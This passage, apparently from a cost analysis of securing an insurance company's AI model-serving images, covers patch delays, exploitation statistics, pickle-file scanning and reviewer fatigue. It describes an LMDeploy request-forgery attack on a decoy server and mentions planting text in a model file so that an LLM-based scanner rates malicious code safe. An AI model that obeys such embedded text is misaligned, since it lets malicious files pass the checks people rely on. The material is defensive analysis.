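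The security company Qualys, which supplied repair records for the study, reports a much shorter time. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, unchanged from before. The two figures probably measure different things, because Qualys counts each copy of a flaw on each machine, while a full repair requires fixing every copy. If the insurance company fixed 11 of its images in a week and forgot the twelfth, it would do well on Qualys's measure and badly on Verizon's.

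In the monthly example, leaving the five flaws open for 43 days instead of 10 would raise the expected harm from $17,500 to about $75,000, an increase much larger than the month's total staff cost.

Qualys found 35% of the copies still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier. Abbasi argues that companies were working as hard as before but had more to fix, since the number of copies rose by 78% in a year to 527 million. Part of that rise could come from Qualys scanning more machines. He also cites Verizon's suggestion that the figures may reflect a natural limit on any process that depends on human triage, scheduled maintenance and approvals. The company should see trial results on its own images before accepting that more staff or better planning would not help, because Qualys sells automation as the way past this limit.

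Serving images may take even longer to repair than these medians suggest, because the insurance company usually has to wait for the developers of its serving software to accept a new version of a library. Podder and colleagues cite research on JavaScript packages in which projects took a median of more than four months to update a library after someone disclosed a flaw in it.

### How quickly attackers use flaws

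Attackers exploit few disclosed flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited ones, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVE records published in the same period. At that rate, the insurance company's 20 disclosures a month would include three or four exploited flaws a year. The rate may differ for software that serves AI models.

Of the flaws that attackers used, 23% had evidence of attacks on or before the day their CVE record appeared, so no re-match could have warned the company about them in time. The median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is cutting the delay from months to hours. This is true of some flaws, but VulnCheck's 80-day median shows that it was not yet typical.

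One fast attack did involve software for serving models, called LMDeploy. It lets a user send a language model the web address of an image, which the server then fetches. The server did not check the address, so a user could make it fetch pages from its operator's internal network. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, reports that someone attacked the company's decoy server, which ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories. The attacker spent eight minutes trying to reach cloud passwords and databases. Nobody had published a working demonstration, but the advisory named the faulty file and parameter.

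Sysdig, which sells software that watches for such attacks, concludes that monthly scans are not enough. According to its timeline, LMDeploy's developers published the advisory on their project page on 18 April 2026, three and a half days before the attack, and NVD had an entry about 30 hours before it. But a company with an event rule that tracked the project page directly would have had time to block the image feature.

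VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026 and saw attackers use 10 of them against its own decoys. The count covers much more software than model-serving images, including tools for building models and automating work, but it shows that attackers now target AI products.

### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Approving fewer models

Retiring unused models does little to reduce triage. If the company removed five models from each image, it would have 240 models instead of 300, but it would still have 12 images and 15 hours of triage a month. Testing would cost $108 less. The company would save more on scheduled reviews. At the earlier estimate of $2,000 for a full review, retiring a model on a six-month cycle saves $4,000 a year.

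Retiring models would leave the company with fewer substitutes when it had to suspend a model. It could keep one tested alternative for each important use and retire the rest.

#### Sharing serving images

Combining the 12 images into four would cut the decision time for a flaw that affects all of them from 9 hours to 3, at 45 minutes per image. However, each image would then serve 75 models, so a failed four-hour upgrade would cost $30,000 instead of $10,000. One model that could not run with the new version of a library might also delay the repair for the other 74.

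The company can save some of the same work without this risk by removing build tools and unused libraries from its images. This would leave less software for scanners to flag and attackers to exploit. An engineer would need to test each smaller image, because a library that seems unused may be loaded for a rare kind of request.

#### Using safer file formats

Suppose 60 of the company's models are pickle files, and a scanner update wrongly flags a quarter of them. Examining those 15 files at 20 minutes each takes 5 hours. Converting all 60 to safetensors might take 120 hours, at two hours per model, so it would save time overall only after more than 24 such updates. A better reason to convert the files is to remove the danger of malicious code.

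The company could keep the pickle files and use a restricted loader, which allows only approved functions, but this would also block some harmless models. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, their loader, PickleBall, could not load 51 of 252 harmless models. Of those 51, 36 belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images.

A rule against pickle would also narrow the choice of new models. Between July 2025 and June 2026, 9.3% of the popular repositories created on Hugging Face used the format, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

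#### Sorting models by risk

Reviewing all 300 models every six months, at $2,000 per review, would cost $100,000 a month, nearly three times the total in the example. If only 30 of the models handle medical details or payments, the company could review those every six months and the other 270 every two years, for $32,500 a month.

If the daily search missed a flaw in one of the 270 models, the next review would come an average of a year later instead of three months. The saving also depends on putting models in the right group, because attackers may choose a neglected model as a way into a more important system.

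Severity scores alone are a poor way to set priorities within a group. In ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig describes two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers widely exploited the one scored 9.3 but almost ignored the one scored 9.9.

CAPE combines severity with evidence about the application, such as whether the faulty code is present and whether a request can reach it. In 24 of 29 projects, it ranked a flaw that met both conditions higher than a severity score did. The comparison is biased towards CAPE because the researchers had no independent expert judgements and defined the important flaws using evidence that CAPE also uses to rank them.

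#### Using AI for triage

DITTO, a pickle scanner built by Qin and colleagues, removes routine instructions from each file and sends the rest, about 28,000 tokens on average, to a language model. Checking 300 files would use 8.5 million tokens and cost $17 at the example's price. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with 0.2 seconds for an ordinary scanner, but its false-alarm rate was much lower.

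DITTO's results depend on the language model, as its misses with GPT-4.1-nano showed. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes on 1,051 files. In 7 of the default model's 20 false alarms, the explanation described ordinary loading, but the verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker might also put text in a file to make the model classify the code as safe. One such attempt failed against DITTO, but one test is too few to rely on.

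The company could let the AI sort the queue and draft an explanation for each finding, while a person makes the decision. Staff could also check a random sample of the findings the AI rated harmless. If this cut each decision from 45 minutes to 15, triage would cost $1,000 less a month. Repairing the five urgent flaws one day sooner would reduce expected harm by $1,750, so the company should judge such a tool mainly by whether it speeds up repairs.

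### Does constant review wear reviewers out?

A critic might argue that this checking will make approvals less reliable. People who see hundreds of alerts, most of them irrelevant, stop reading carefully and eventually approve whatever they are shown. The registry would then list recent review dates for models that nobody had really reviewed.

There is some evidence for this. In a survey of 600 cybersecurity professionals cited by Podder and colleagues, 63% said they received more alerts than they could act on. JFrog reported that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face, including widely used ones, had the label "suspicious" in March 2025, and claimed that users ignored it. JFrog gave no data on how users behaved and has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the claim is easy to believe.

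Software can do most of the re-matching without a person. At the spring 2026 rate, the CVE Program publishes about 5,200 records a month. In the example, the company's software can compare each record with 12 component lists and discard those that don't match, which leaves people with 20 disclosures a month, or about one every working day. This works only if the records and component lists are good enough for software to read, and someone will still have to check matches with missing data.

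The reply is weaker for re-approval. After a routine update of all 12 images, a reviewer would have 300 sets of new test results to check, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Nearly all the results would show no important change, and people learn to approve results like these without reading them.

The company could instead set limits in advance and let software renew an approval when the test results are within them. If the tests flagged 15 models by chance, a reviewer would have 15 cases to examine instead of 300. The company would be relying more on its tests, so a person should still check the limits and the choice of test cases at each scheduled review.

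The company can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention by adding a few invented cases each month that a careful reviewer ought to reject, such as a model whose file hash doesn't match the approved one. If reviewers approve these cases, the company should reduce the number of decisions it asks them to make before it adds any more checks.
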